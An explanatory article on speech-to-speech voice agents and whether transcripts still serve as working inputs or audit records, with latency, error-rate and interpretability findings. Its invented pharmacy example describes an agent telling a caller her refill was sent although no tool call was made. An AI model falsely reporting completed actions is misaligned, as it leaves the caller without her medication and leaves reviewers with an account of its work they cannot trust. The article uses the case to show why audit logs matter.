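# Do Speech-to-Speech Voice Agents Still Need Transcripts? Transcription as a Safety and Audit Record

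## How voice agents work and where text appears in them

A voice agent is an AI system that converses in speech and can take actions through software. Businesses use them on phone lines to take reservations, look up orders or issue refunds, and consumers talk to them in apps. Early voice agents turned the caller's speech into text before working out a reply. Many newer ones take in audio and produce audio directly, so they can answer without transcribing the caller's words. Whether these newer agents still need a transcript depends on what the transcript was used for, which in turn depends on the agent's design.

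Voice agents use three designs today. ChatGPT Voice, the spoken mode of OpenAI's chatbot, illustrates all three because it has used each in turn.

### The cascade

A cascade is a chain of three programs that pass text from one to the next. The first uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn speech into written words. The second, a large language model, reads those words and writes a reply. The third uses speech synthesis to turn that reply into audio.

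The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 responded in text, and another simple model converted that response to audio. GPT-4 therefore received no audio. If the transcription model wrote "Thursday" when the user had said "Tuesday", GPT-4 could correct the error only from the rest of the conversation.

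ChatGPT's Standard voice mode still uses this design. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page, the company deletes the audio once transcription ends, even if it failed, unless the user has agreed to share recordings for training. So the mode that relies most on its transcript normally leaves no recording to check it against. OpenAI chose this storage policy, and a developer who builds a cascade can keep the audio.

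### The turn-based speech-to-speech model

In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single neural network trained on text, images and audio together. Advanced Voice Mode, the next generation of ChatGPT Voice, used one model to process the user's audio and generate the spoken answer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A model that takes in audio and produces audio without a separate recogniser is called a speech-to-speech model.

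When a user speaks to a voice agent, a very small model called the turn detector estimates when they have finished, largely from silence. The large model starts processing that stretch of audio only after the detector judges that the user has finished. It then generates a spoken reply, and the system waits for the next stretch. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that guessing too soon cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the response feel sluggish.

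Outside developers can build on OpenAI's speech-to-speech models through its Realtime API. The API guide, *Realtime conversations*, describes the exchange as running "without an intermediate text-to-speech or speech-to-text step". As in text chat, however, the conversation is still a sequence of separate messages, each with one speaker and a definite end, which makes it fairly easy to write down.

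### The full-duplex model

A full-duplex voice agent can listen and speak at the same time, without fixed turns. The term comes from telecommunications, where it describes a link that transmits and receives at once, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A telephone line is full-duplex, unlike a walkie-talkie, on which one person must finish before the other can start.

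GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a full-duplex model, meaning that it continuously processes incoming audio even while it generates its own. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or invoke a tool. The audio path has no turn detector. The model's output is a continuous stream of sound, including the small "mhmm" a listener makes to show attention. When a request needs a web search, longer reasoning or an action, GPT-Live hands it to a separate model, an arrangement known as delegation.

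Such a conversation is hard to write down because people and the agent may talk over each other, and nothing in the audio marks where a message ends. Yet ChatGPT's chat window, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems, still require separate messages from a user and an assistant. Uberti and Malkani describe how a server creates these messages by using partial transcripts and timing signals to infer who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, and its wording, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. Once one speaker has held the floor for long enough, the server makes the message final. A brief "okay" from the assistant in the middle of the user's sentence may not become a message. The screen shows the provisional version, while the analytics log records only the final one. This processing happens off the live audio path, so the agent can keep talking.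 The neat order of turns in the finished transcript is partly a result of the server's rule for dividing speech into messages.

Nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live, according to an OpenAI statement reported by McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. OpenAI plans to retire Standard and Advanced on December 11, 2026, although live video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced until GPT-Live can handle them. Outside ChatGPT, OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Voice agents*, still presents all three designs and suggests the cascade where each stage needs to be visible or replaceable.

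### Where text can exist in a call

A call can produce text of what the user said, what the agent said, and what the agent sent to other software. On GPT-Live, a developer can follow all three through a single monitoring connection. According to OpenAI's documentation for server-side controls, this connection carries transcript fragments for the user and the assistant, along with events from the delegated work. The three kinds of text come from quite different sources.

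A cascade must transcribe the user's words before it can do anything else. In a turn-based speech-to-speech system, the developer can request a parallel transcript from a separate recogniser, but the speech model does not use it to reply. This transcription is off by default in the Realtime API, and OpenAI tells developers in its reference pages to treat the result as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". OpenAI also warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the reply, because the recogniser runs independently of the speech model. GPT-Live has built-in caller transcripts, as OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), but developers do not have to use them.

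A speech recogniser and a speech model can interpret the same audio differently. In an insurance call described in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote that the user had had an "otoo accident", while the speech model correctly replied about an auto accident. *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes transcripts that are wrong even though the model has handled the audio correctly. One developer there has decided to treat the transcript as "a FYI only".

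In a cascade, the agent's words exist as text before they become sound, because the synthesiser needs a script. A speech-to-speech model doesn't need one, but it may generate text, called its text stream, along with its audio or just before it. The Realtime API has a dedicated event for the text of the agent's speech, and GPT-Live's replies appear in the ChatGPT window while the user is hearing them. In both cases, the text doesn't prove that the user heard every word, because the user may interrupt or a safety filter may cut off the audio. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* therefore advises developers to check a message's playback before marking it as delivered.

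Text also appears in tool calls, which are structured requests a model sends to make other software do something. A tool call names a function, such as one that books an appointment, and gives its arguments, such as a date and a time. The application runs the function and returns the result under the call's identifying number. In an example from OpenAI's guide to delegation, the result consists of the status "confirmed" and an order number. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, the event that carries the arguments is what separates a voice agent from a voice chatbot, because without it the model can only talk. The tool log is the stored record of tool calls and their results.

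Of the three kinds of text, only the tool call is needed in all three designs, at least for an agent that takes actions. Booking systems and databases do not accept speech, so the agent must send its requests to them as text, however little text the conversation contains. A developer can store those requests.

### Working input and record

A transcript can serve as a working input or as a record, and most confusion about whether voice agents need one comes from conflating the two. A transcript is a working input if the agent's reply depends on it: changing a word may change the reply, and without the transcript the agent cannot answer at all. It is a record if the reply does not depend on it, so the caller would have heard the same thing without it.

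In a cascade, the recogniser's text is a working input, and it also becomes a record if someone stores it. A speech-to-speech model has no intermediate transcript, but an agent built on one can still keep a transcript as a record. Soniox, which sells speech recognition and so has an interest in the matter, expresses the common view that an auditor of such a model has no transcript from the middle of the process to consult "unless the model is built to emit one". Such transcripts are now common. ChatGPT adds one to the user's chat history after a Live conversation, and OpenAI keeps the audio clips with it for 30 days. Because the audio is retained, Live keeps more evidence of what the user said than Standard does by default.

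The parallel transcript is still a weaker record than a cascade's log. If a cascade's log contains the word "Thursday", then the language model received "Thursday", even if the caller said something else. A parallel transcript doesn't show what the speech model received, because it was never an input to that model. Its errors are also harder to notice. In a cascade, a transcription error tends to come out during the call, such as when the agent offers the wrong day and the caller objects, but an error in a parallel transcript has no effect on the conversation. OpenAI's help pages warn that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records".

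A transcript can be merely a record of the conversation when an agent speaks but an input when it acts. GPT-Live offers a mode called client delegation, in which developers' own software carries out the delegated work. OpenAI explains that in this mode, the event announcing a task contains an identifier and a time but not the caller's request. The software has to work out the request from the transcript and whatever else it knows about the task. Such an agent could discuss Tuesday correctly with the caller but book Thursday because the transcript was wrong. In its sample instructions for the backend, OpenAI warns that transcripts can contain mistakes and tells the model to ask about unclear details instead of guessing. Whether an agent needs a transcript therefore depends on which of its outputs is being considered.

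### An invented pharmacy call

In this invented example, a pharmacy has put a speech-to-speech agent on its phone line. The agent can request a refill through one tool, and a separate recogniser produces a parallel transcript, which neither the agent nor the tool uses. A caller asks for a refill of her 15 mg tablets. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound similar over the phone, and the recogniser writes 50 mg. The agent tells her that the refill has been sent, without repeating the dose, but it never made a tool call.

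Suppose the pharmacy kept a recording, the transcript and a complete tool log. Here is what someone checking the call would find in each.

| | Dose the caller asked for | What the agent told her | Whether a refill request went out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 15 mg | The refill has been sent | Only the agent's word for it |
| Transcript | 50 mg, which is wrong | The refill has been sent | Only the agent's word for it |
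| Tool log | Nothing | Nothing | No request and no result |

The call contains two unrelated faults. The recogniser's error did not cause the missing refill, because nothing in the call depended on the transcript. If the agent had used client delegation and actually requested the refill, the request that reached the pharmacy might have been for 50 mg. Someone who read only the transcript would wrongly conclude that the caller wanted 50 mg and that her request had gone through.

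A reviewer who listens to the recording can correct the dose but cannot tell that the agent's statement about the refill is false, because it sounds the same as a true one. Only the tool log reveals the error, since it has no entry for the refill, and a missing entry is good evidence only if the log captures every call. OpenAI therefore advises developers who test voice agents to save the audio, events, tool results and application state, and to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions. Recordings are also not made by default. GPT-Live can provide one with the caller and the agent on separate channels, but only if the developer turned on storage when the session began.

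None of the three sources shows whether the agent itself understood 15 mg or 50 mg. It did not repeat the dose aloud, and it never made the tool call that would have contained the number.

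## The case for removing transcription

Companies that sell speech-to-speech models make three claims against the cascade. Passing text from model to model makes the caller wait longer for a reply. Any word the recogniser gets wrong reaches the language model as though the caller had said it. Transcription also discards tone of voice, hesitation and overlapping speech. Ultravox's *Speech-to-Speech Voice Agents*, a guide from one such company, makes the points about delay and error and adds that cascades struggle with interruptions. OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-Live, arguing that each handoff in a chain adds delay and another chance to lose the timing and rhythm of the conversation.

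If all these claims are correct, a transcript in the middle of a voice agent only makes the conversation worse, and the only reason left to produce one is to keep a record. The claim about delay has the least support from 2026 measurements.

### A delay budget for one turn

Research across ten languages found that people in conversation most often begin a reply within 200 ms of the last speaker's final word. To reply that quickly, they must start preparing an answer before their turn comes. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite this finding in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) and show how much slower current agents are.

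In the simplest cascade, each program finishes before the next one starts. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a Salesforce tutorial by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), puts the delay at about 400 ms for recognition, 800 ms for the language model and 400 ms for synthesis, or 1.6 seconds in all. The usual remedy is streaming, in which the recogniser transcribes while the caller is still speaking, and the synthesiser starts on the first sentence of the reply while the language model writes the second. With streaming, Qiu and colleagues measured 755 ms to the first audio, close to the 702 ms they measured for Qwen3-Omni, a speech-to-speech model, through its maker's cloud service.

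The 755 ms consists of 296 ms for the language model to start, 143 ms to complete a first sentence and 316 ms for synthesis. It excludes recognition and the 700 ms of silence that the system requires before it treats the caller as finished, so someone on the phone would wait nearly a second and a half.

A useful budget therefore starts when the caller stops talking and ends when the caller hears an answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues at Freight Technologies, which wants an agent to negotiate freight rates by phone in Spanish, measured that interval. A program played recorded lines from a trucking company to three agents, in 77 calls each, and timed their answers. Two of the agents were cascades, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit from the same recogniser, language model and synthesiser. The third was GPT-Live. The table gives median times for GPT-Live and Pipecat, the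 faster cascade, on replies that needed no tool call.

| Pipecat (cascade) | ms | GPT-Live (speech-to-speech) | ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's audio reaches the agent | 186 | OpenAI's service returns the text of the caller's last word | 1,085 |
| Wait for the end of the turn, plus synthesis | about 930 | Model starts its answer, by its own timestamps | 600 |
| Recognition, during that wait | adds nothing | Answer reaches the company's computer | 291 |
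| Language model starts its reply | 687 | Answer reaches the caller | 169 |
| Answer reaches the caller | 3 | | |
| **Whole wait** | **1,807** | **Whole wait** | **2,147** |

Subtracting the other stages from Pipecat's total leaves the 930 ms, which is approximate because medians do not add up exactly.

Recognition took a median of 231 ms, but it ran while a separate detector was still checking whether the caller had finished speaking. In 99.3% of Pipecat's replies, the recogniser finished before the detector, so removing the recogniser from this cascade would have saved the caller almost no time.

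The same fact weakens the usual defence of cascades, which is based on how much faster recognisers have become. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* lists about 128 ms of processing time for the streaming version, with a word error rate (WER) of 2.5%. *Speech-to-speech voice agents* (Foster, 2026) reports 86 ms from the end of speech to the final transcript and about a second for a whole well-built cascade. Foster wrote it for AssemblyAI, which sells recognition and synthesis, so both companies are describing their own products. But a cascade that spends most of a second on other things gains nothing from a recogniser that finishes 100 ms sooner, unless the developer also finds a quicker way to detect the end of a turn.

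Estimates of about a second for a voice agent's response time are common. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) allows 150 to 300 ms for recognizing speech and detecting when it ends, about 500 ms for the language model and 100 to 200 ms for synthesis. These figures are plausible for the stages, but a caller also waits for the audio to travel. In the freight test, Pipecat's own latency metric was 9% lower than the listener's actual wait, and LiveKit's was 22% lower.

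Each tool call added between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds in all three agents, more than any difference between their designs did. Across all replies, with and without tools, the median wait was 2.44 seconds for GPT-Live, 2.62 for Pipecat and 3.09 for LiveKit, whose audio travelled to a cloud server and back. The gap between GPT-Live and Pipecat is small enough to be chance, and GPT-Live's overall figure is low mainly because it called tools in half as many replies. A cascade can also hide some of the delay from tool calls. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes one that chooses and runs a tool while the recogniser is still working.

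The freight test gave Pipecat an advantage in one respect, because it ran on the same computer as the program playing the caller. Speech models answered sooner in other tests. *TASTE2* (2026) timed ChatGPT Voice through its mobile app in March 2026, four months before GPT-Live. The first audio came 1,056 ms after a four-second input and 2,240 ms after a minute of speech. Larger gaps in the literature often come from weak cascades. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the cascade took 8.78 seconds to produce its first word because its three programs ran strictly in sequence, and almost nobody would use that system for phone calls.

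### Why a full-duplex model need not wait for silence

A cascade's delay, then, comes largely from waiting for the end of the caller's turn, and turn-based speech-to-speech models have that wait too. The detector relies mainly on silence, which takes time to accumulate. LiveKit's language model starts on a reply before the detector has decided, so a median of 189 ms of the model's work overlapped with the wait, but the synthesiser doesn't start until after the decision. LiveKit's detector usually took 578 ms. In 31.2% of replies, it wrongly treated the caller as unfinished and ran to its limit of 2.5 seconds. Shortening the wait, however, splits the caller's lines more often. Pipecat required only 0.2 seconds of silence and split lines 513 times in 77 calls, though it joined the pieces before answering. LiveKit required 0.55 seconds and split them 43 times.

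A full-duplex model can start speaking without first deciding whether the caller has finished. It processes the caller's audio throughout, so by the last word it has already processed the rest of the sentence. If it starts too early and the caller carries on, it is still receiving the caller's audio and can stop. Because a false start causes only a moment of overlap, the model can act on less evidence.

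In short sessions with one-line instructions and no tools, GPT-Live's timestamps show it starting to answer about 200 ms before the end of the caller's line over one type of connection, and just as the line ended over another. This matches human timing, but the caller got little benefit because the first audio still arrived 1.2 to 1.3 seconds after they stopped speaking. In the main test, nearly 1.4 seconds of every wait was spent on the trip through the network and OpenAI's service. The network accounted for little of that, and Popoca Moran and colleagues could not determine from outside what caused the rest. OpenAI's published figure of 0.8 seconds matches the model's timestamps and excludes the trip.

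The architecture removes a source of delay, but the current service adds most of it back. GPT-Live still made its first sound 471 ms sooner than Pipecat, because it often opens with "mm" or "let me check". Callers may well experience that as speed.

### Errors that reach the language model

The claim about recognition errors has better support. In the freight test, the word error rate was 6.03% for Pipecat, 4.93% for LiveKit and 1.47% for GPT-Live. For sums of money, the words that matter most in a negotiation, the error rates were 13.01%, 12.61% and 2.86%.

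In one line, the caller first says he was thinking of eighteen thousand pesos, then corrects it to eighteen thousand five hundred. The cascades' recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred". When the reply showed which amount the agent was using, Pipecat used 18,000 in seven of eight cases and LiveKit in all four, while GPT-Live used 18,500 in all seven. Every time a cascade got the amount wrong, "five hundred" was missing from its transcript, and the language model could not have recovered it because it had no access to the audio.

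GPT-Live also produces a transcript of the caller, and that transcript contained the "five hundred" in all 13 calls. The text model that handled GPT-Live's tool calls was reading it, so the errors should not be attributed to transcription itself. A cascade with an equally accurate transcript would presumably have used the right amount too. The test shows only that one recogniser, with default settings, did worse than GPT-Live on one man's recorded Spanish, and Popoca Moran and colleagues decline to extend the result to cascades in general. Ultravox accepts that speech models can also mishear people in noise or with strong accents.

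One partial remedy is for the agent to repeat an amount and ask for confirmation before acting on it. Another is for the developer to give the recogniser the agent's latest question, to prime it for an answer such as an email address or a date. Foster reports that the second method cut word errors by 10.2% across 20,000 recordings on an earlier AssemblyAI model, and notes that it requires a separate recogniser.

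Defenders of the cascade answer more broadly that a better language model is worth some loss in the input. Pappas (2026) argues in *Beat the Black Box* that a cascade can adopt the strongest text model as soon as it appears, whereas the reasoning inside a fully native speech model improves only when its maker retrains the whole model. Pappas is chief executive of Modulate, which sells voice analysis for cascades, but Ultravox's history partly supports his argument. Sharma's *Are Speech-to-Speech Models Ready to Replace Cascade Models?*, based on an interview with Ultravox co-founder Zach Koch, reports that the company built its early models on Llama 3 70B, but they fell behind newer text models on reasoning and tool use, and the company had to switch to a different base model.

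Delegation has since made this argument much weaker. Developers can pair GPT-Live with GPT-6 Astra or another company's text model, and can replace that model without changing the voice. The speech model decides when to delegate, so its judgement still matters.

### Tone and overlap

Pappas concedes that a plain transcript discards tone, and calls tone "the most valuable part of the conversation". For example, when a caller complains that nobody has called back for three days, the words alone do not show whether the caller is furious or just tired.

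His answer is to send the language model more than words. Modulate's product, Velma, adds labels such as "frustrated" to the transcript, with an intensity and a confidence score, along with speech rate, pauses and raised voices. This is a reasonable reply, but somebody has to choose the labels in advance, and any cue they didn't think to label is still lost. A speech model receives everything in the audio, but it may not use the tone.

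Labels help less with overlap, because a sequence of messages has no natural place for two people talking at once. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested this by playing a listener's "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was speaking. Pipecat stopped talking in 26 of 28 cases, and in 10 of those 26 it continued as though the caller had answered a question. LiveKit stopped in 21 of 22 and treated the sound as an answer in 5. GPT-Live stopped in 20 of 29 and treated the sound as an answer once, but its stops are hard to interpret because it also paused in 13 of 29 comparable moments when nobody had spoken.

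In one Pipecat call, the caller had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to say that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something. The caller said "ok" after hearing only the first few words, and the agent registered a deal at 16,500. It did so because the caller appeared to have consented in the conversation log, which contained the agent's whole message, ending with a question about whether they had agreed, followed by the caller's "Ok."

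An "ok" spoken over the agent closed a deal in 3 of Pipecat's 15 calls, 2 of LiveKit's and none of GPT-Live's. These numbers are small and were not tested statistically, and Pipecat and LiveKit both have settings for ignoring such sounds, which were off in these calls. Still, this seems the most solid part of the case against transcription, because a better recogniser would have written down the same "ok".

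### What people prefer

OpenAI's main evidence that people like the result comes from its July 2026 launch of GPT-Live. OpenAI had people hold matched five-to-ten-minute conversations with GPT-Live and with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. It reports that they "strongly preferred" GPT-Live overall and on turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, but it gave no percentages in its announcement.

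The comparison has little bearing on transcription. Advanced Voice Mode was itself a speech-to-speech model, so neither system used a transcript to produce its replies. OpenAI tested full-duplex against turn-based conversation and did not include a good modern cascade.

*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), from the research firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which paid participants carry out the same errand, such as ordering a takeaway, with two unidentified systems and then say which they preferred. The votes produce an Elo score, as used in chess. In the firm's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, an early ranking of 21 systems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came first with 1,046 points. A cascade from ElevenLabs came fifth with 937, ahead of two newer OpenAI speech models, GPT-Realtime-2 and 2.1. The 109-point gap means that about 65% of people would choose Gemini over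 the ElevenLabs cascade in a direct comparison. Cascades from Deepgram and Inworld scored 882 and 785.

These three cascades performed respectably, though they are not the best that could be built. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company tests each vendor's default system or the configuration the vendor requests. The language models listed for the three are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which are small and old by late 2026. The arena has not tested the design that Pappas recommends, which combines a frontier text model with labels for tone.

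Speech models had improved by early December. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranks only native audio models, using an index that combines reasoning, simulated customer service, human preference and task success. Phonic 1.1 led with 90.1, followed by the older Phonic 1 at 88.9 and Grok Voice 3.0 at 85.5. GPT-Live scored 83.3 when paired with Astra. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index in June, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2, though the firm has since changed the index's components.

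On preference alone, GPT-Live scored 984 or 1,001, depending on the text model behind it. GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older turn-based model from OpenAI, scored 1,000. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because the opponent was different and the calls were errands instead of open conversation. It suggests that full-duplex has a smaller advantage in errands, such as booking a dentist appointment, than in casual conversation.

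Speed appears to matter to participants. Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rises as the time to first audio falls, although faster models may be better in other ways too. Removing the recogniser does not guarantee a fast response. Gemini 4 Live produces its first audio in 0.39 seconds, while StepAudio 3 Realtime takes 8.83 seconds. Participants may also prefer a call that fails. The early leader completed only 74.6% of its tasks, and ServiceNow's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* reports a similar trade-off across 20 systems with and without a recogniser.

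### Who sells what, and what businesses use

Every company quoted here recommends the design it supplies. OpenAI and Ultravox offer speech models. AssemblyAI sells the recogniser and synthesiser at either end of a cascade, and Foster calls the cascade the only design ready for production in 2026. Modulate sells labels that would compensate for a cascade's loss of tone, and Pappas says a cascade can do everything a speech-to-speech model can.

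They also make claims about what businesses already use, none of which is based on an independent count. Qiu and colleagues write that all production voice agents are cascades, but give no data. Sharma, who runs the testing company Hamming, says that most are. Pappas cites Hamming's analysis of more than four million calls as support, but the agents Hamming analysed may not be typical.

"Most" may well be right, but "all" has been wrong since at least September 2026, when OpenAI quoted Yelp's chief technology officer on using GPT-Live to answer calls to restaurants about reservations and food orders. Nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now talks to GPT-Live, so the balance has already shifted among consumers.

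## Whether speech models transcribe internally anyway

A speech model given the caller's audio may not use the tone in it, although the complaint that transcription discards tone assumes it will. The model could convert the speech into something like text inside its own network and answer from that, in which case it would behave much like a cascade. The fullest evidence that some models do this is in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* by Billa (2026), an independent researcher. Billa tested speech LLMs, which are language models that accept audio directly, and concluded that in most of their current uses they are "expensive cascades".

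If a speech model forms its own transcript internally, and someone could extract it, an auditor would have a much better record of what the agent was working from than a parallel transcript provides.

### How much a transcript leaves out

Billa starts with a measure of what transcription loses. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let A be the audio, T the recogniser's transcript of it, and Y the right answer to some question about it. The acoustic surplus is

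I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

or, in plain words, how much more the audio reveals about the answer than the transcript does.

The surplus is close to zero when sorting news stories by topic, because the words alone show that a report on a football match is about sport. It can be large when detecting sarcasm. Suppose a caller who says "great, thanks" is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. The transcript is the same in both cases, but the tone could show which one the caller meant, so the surplus could be as much as one bit.

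How much information the audio adds to the transcript depends on the recogniser as well as the question. In the freight test, the recogniser dropped "five hundred" from a price, so the audio contained more information about the price than the transcript did. None of that extra information came from tone.

Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is near zero, a speech LLM and a cascade built on the same language model should answer each question alike and even make the same mistakes.

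### Comparing a speech model with its own cascade

A speech LLM usually consists of an audio encoder attached to an existing text model, called its backbone. If it is compared with a cascade that uses a newer text model, any difference in their answers could come from how they handle audio or from one text model being better. Billa therefore built matched cascades, which joined Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to the same backbone as the speech LLM under test: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. Google doesn't release the backbone of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Billa compared that model with a cascade based on Qwen2.5-7B.

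Accuracy alone would not show whether two systems work alike, since each could get 80% right while failing on different questions. Billa used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With four equally common topics, two systems would agree on 25% of stories by chance, and a kappa of 0.93 would mean they agreed on about 95%.

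The table shows how closely Ultravox matched its cascade. The last column shows how often the two would pick the same wrong answer by chance.

| Task | Agreement (κ) | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, four choices | 0.93 | 96% | 33% |
| Common-sense question, five choices | 0.78 | 85% | 25% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.75 | Only one wrong answer exists | – |
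| Emotion in TV dialogue, seven choices | 0.52 | 68% | 17% |
| Sarcasm in TV clips, yes or no | 0.55 | Only one wrong answer exists | – |

For comparison, two cascades that shared a language model but used a large and a small version of Whisper agreed at 0.93 to 0.98 on the first three tasks. On news topics, Ultravox was about as close to its cascade as these two were to each other. On common-sense questions and sentiment, it was similar to its cascade but clearly not the same. Agreement was higher when the cascade used the same backbone as Ultravox. With Qwen2.5-7B instead, kappa on the common-sense questions was only 0.65.

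The shared mistakes are weaker evidence of internal transcription than they seem. In 81% of the news stories that both systems got wrong, the transcription was correct, but the shared language model put the story in the wrong category. Any system that got the words right and used that language model might have made the same mistake, even without transcribing anything. Shared mishearings are better evidence. In one question, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

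Qwen2-Audio differed from Ultravox. Its agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that need only the words, and matching the backbone lowered agreement on sentiment from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa accepts that this model processes speech differently from a cascade and describes equivalence as a spectrum. "Expensive cascade" fairly describes Ultravox, but not speech LLMs in general.

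### Same words, different answers

Speech models can do much worse on spoken words than text models do on the same words in writing. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) defines the text-speech understanding gap as the original text model's accuracy on written questions minus its speech-adapted version's accuracy on the same questions read aloud. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the gap averaged 17.8 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio, 20.1 for GLM-4-Voice and 5.0 for the newer Qwen2.5-Omni. Two cascades lost only 2.2 and 2.5 points. A model that worked from an accurate internal transcript and kept its backbone's abilities would not lose 18 points.

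Cuervo and colleagues trace the gap to two effects of training on speech. The model loses some of what it could do with text, and it learns to continue a spoken sentence differently from the same sentence in writing. In their experiments, the second effect explained far more of the poor results on speech. They reduced it by training the speech model to reproduce the text model's predictions for the same words. This cut the gap to 4.6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, so training causes at least part of it.

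Similar internal patterns do not guarantee the same answer either. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same questions as speech and as text. The two versions produced similar patterns in the model's middle layers. In the last layers the patterns diverged, and the model often favoured the right answer more strongly for one version than for the other. On puzzles that require tracking who is lying and who is telling the truth, it got 89.6% right from text and 52.0% from speech.

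This weakens one step in Billa's reasoning, which is that any model that recovers the transcript must make the same predictions as a cascade when the surplus is near zero. Two systems can have the same information and use it differently. Hsu and colleagues also found that a cascade beat Qwen2.5-Omni by 7.5 points on a set of reasoning tasks and lost to it by 11 on general knowledge, although part of the difference may come from how the transcripts laid out the questions and answer options.

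Background noise has produced the sharpest disagreement. Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker. The cascade with Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, while the speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash began two points ahead of the cascade on sentiment and ended 5.6 behind, so a company that chose it after testing without noise would have picked the worse system for noisy places.

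Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with cascades that paired Whisper with text models of the same size, and trained both on the same written examples of home-assistant commands. On a test set that required function calls, the larger speech model scored 90.2% in quiet conditions and its cascade scored 89.7%. With babble as loud as the speaker, they scored 55.3% and 44.8%. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), two members of the same team reported that Qwen2.5-Omni beat its cascade on spoken Korean questions at every noise level.

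The speech model's lead was less consistent on exact details. When asked for rap music, the smaller version correctly chose to play music but entered "rock" as the genre, while the cascade copied "rap" from its transcript. A voice agent that made this mistake would call the right tool with a wrong argument.

The disagreement may be due partly to the newer model and more to synthetic speech. For every task that can be solved from the words alone, Billa used computer-generated voices, which are unusually easy to transcribe. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a cascade that answered 11.1% of questions correctly from natural recordings and 65.9% when a synthesiser read out the same material. Billa's noise result is therefore a poor guide to how current models handle real phone calls. The newer results are only somewhat better, since they all concern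 one model family.

### Looking inside the network

Billa also looked for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every position in the input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Billa examined these states in three ways.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as the speaker's pitch, from the hidden state. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. In the last layer tested, Billa's probes could still recover loudness well and pitch less well. They could also recover some of the spoken text. In Ultravox, the share of characters they got right rose from 3% at the first layer to 20% at the last, as if the language model were identifying the words layer by layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the share started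 at about 50% and fell to 29% near the end, which suggests that the audio encoder had already identified much of the text.

A language model's final step turns its last hidden state into a prediction of the next token, a word or part of a word. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies that step to earlier hidden states to see which token each one most resembles. In Ultravox, almost nothing readable appeared until past the middle of the network. At the last layer tested, 34% of the tokens read out occurred in the true transcript. In Qwen2-Audio, that share peaked at 23%, and the output was in fragments of several languages.

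Billa tested whether the model depends on the text by using LEACE, which finds the directions in a hidden state that predict a chosen property and removes them while the model runs. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy after Billa removed 159 directions that predict words, 159 random directions, or the 2 that predict pitch and loudness.

| Task | Intact | Text erased | Random directions erased | Pitch and loudness erased |
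|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 82.9% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| Sentiment | 86.1% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Common sense | 70.4% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 50.8% |
| Emotion | 40.8% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 37.7% |
| Sarcasm | 57.2% | 0.3% | 51.2% | 53.2% |

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy also fell to zero on every task when Billa erased text. Random erasure had little effect on accuracy for news topics and sentiment, but lowered it by about 12 points on common-sense questions and by more than half on emotion. Billa concludes that both models need their internal text to do these tasks.

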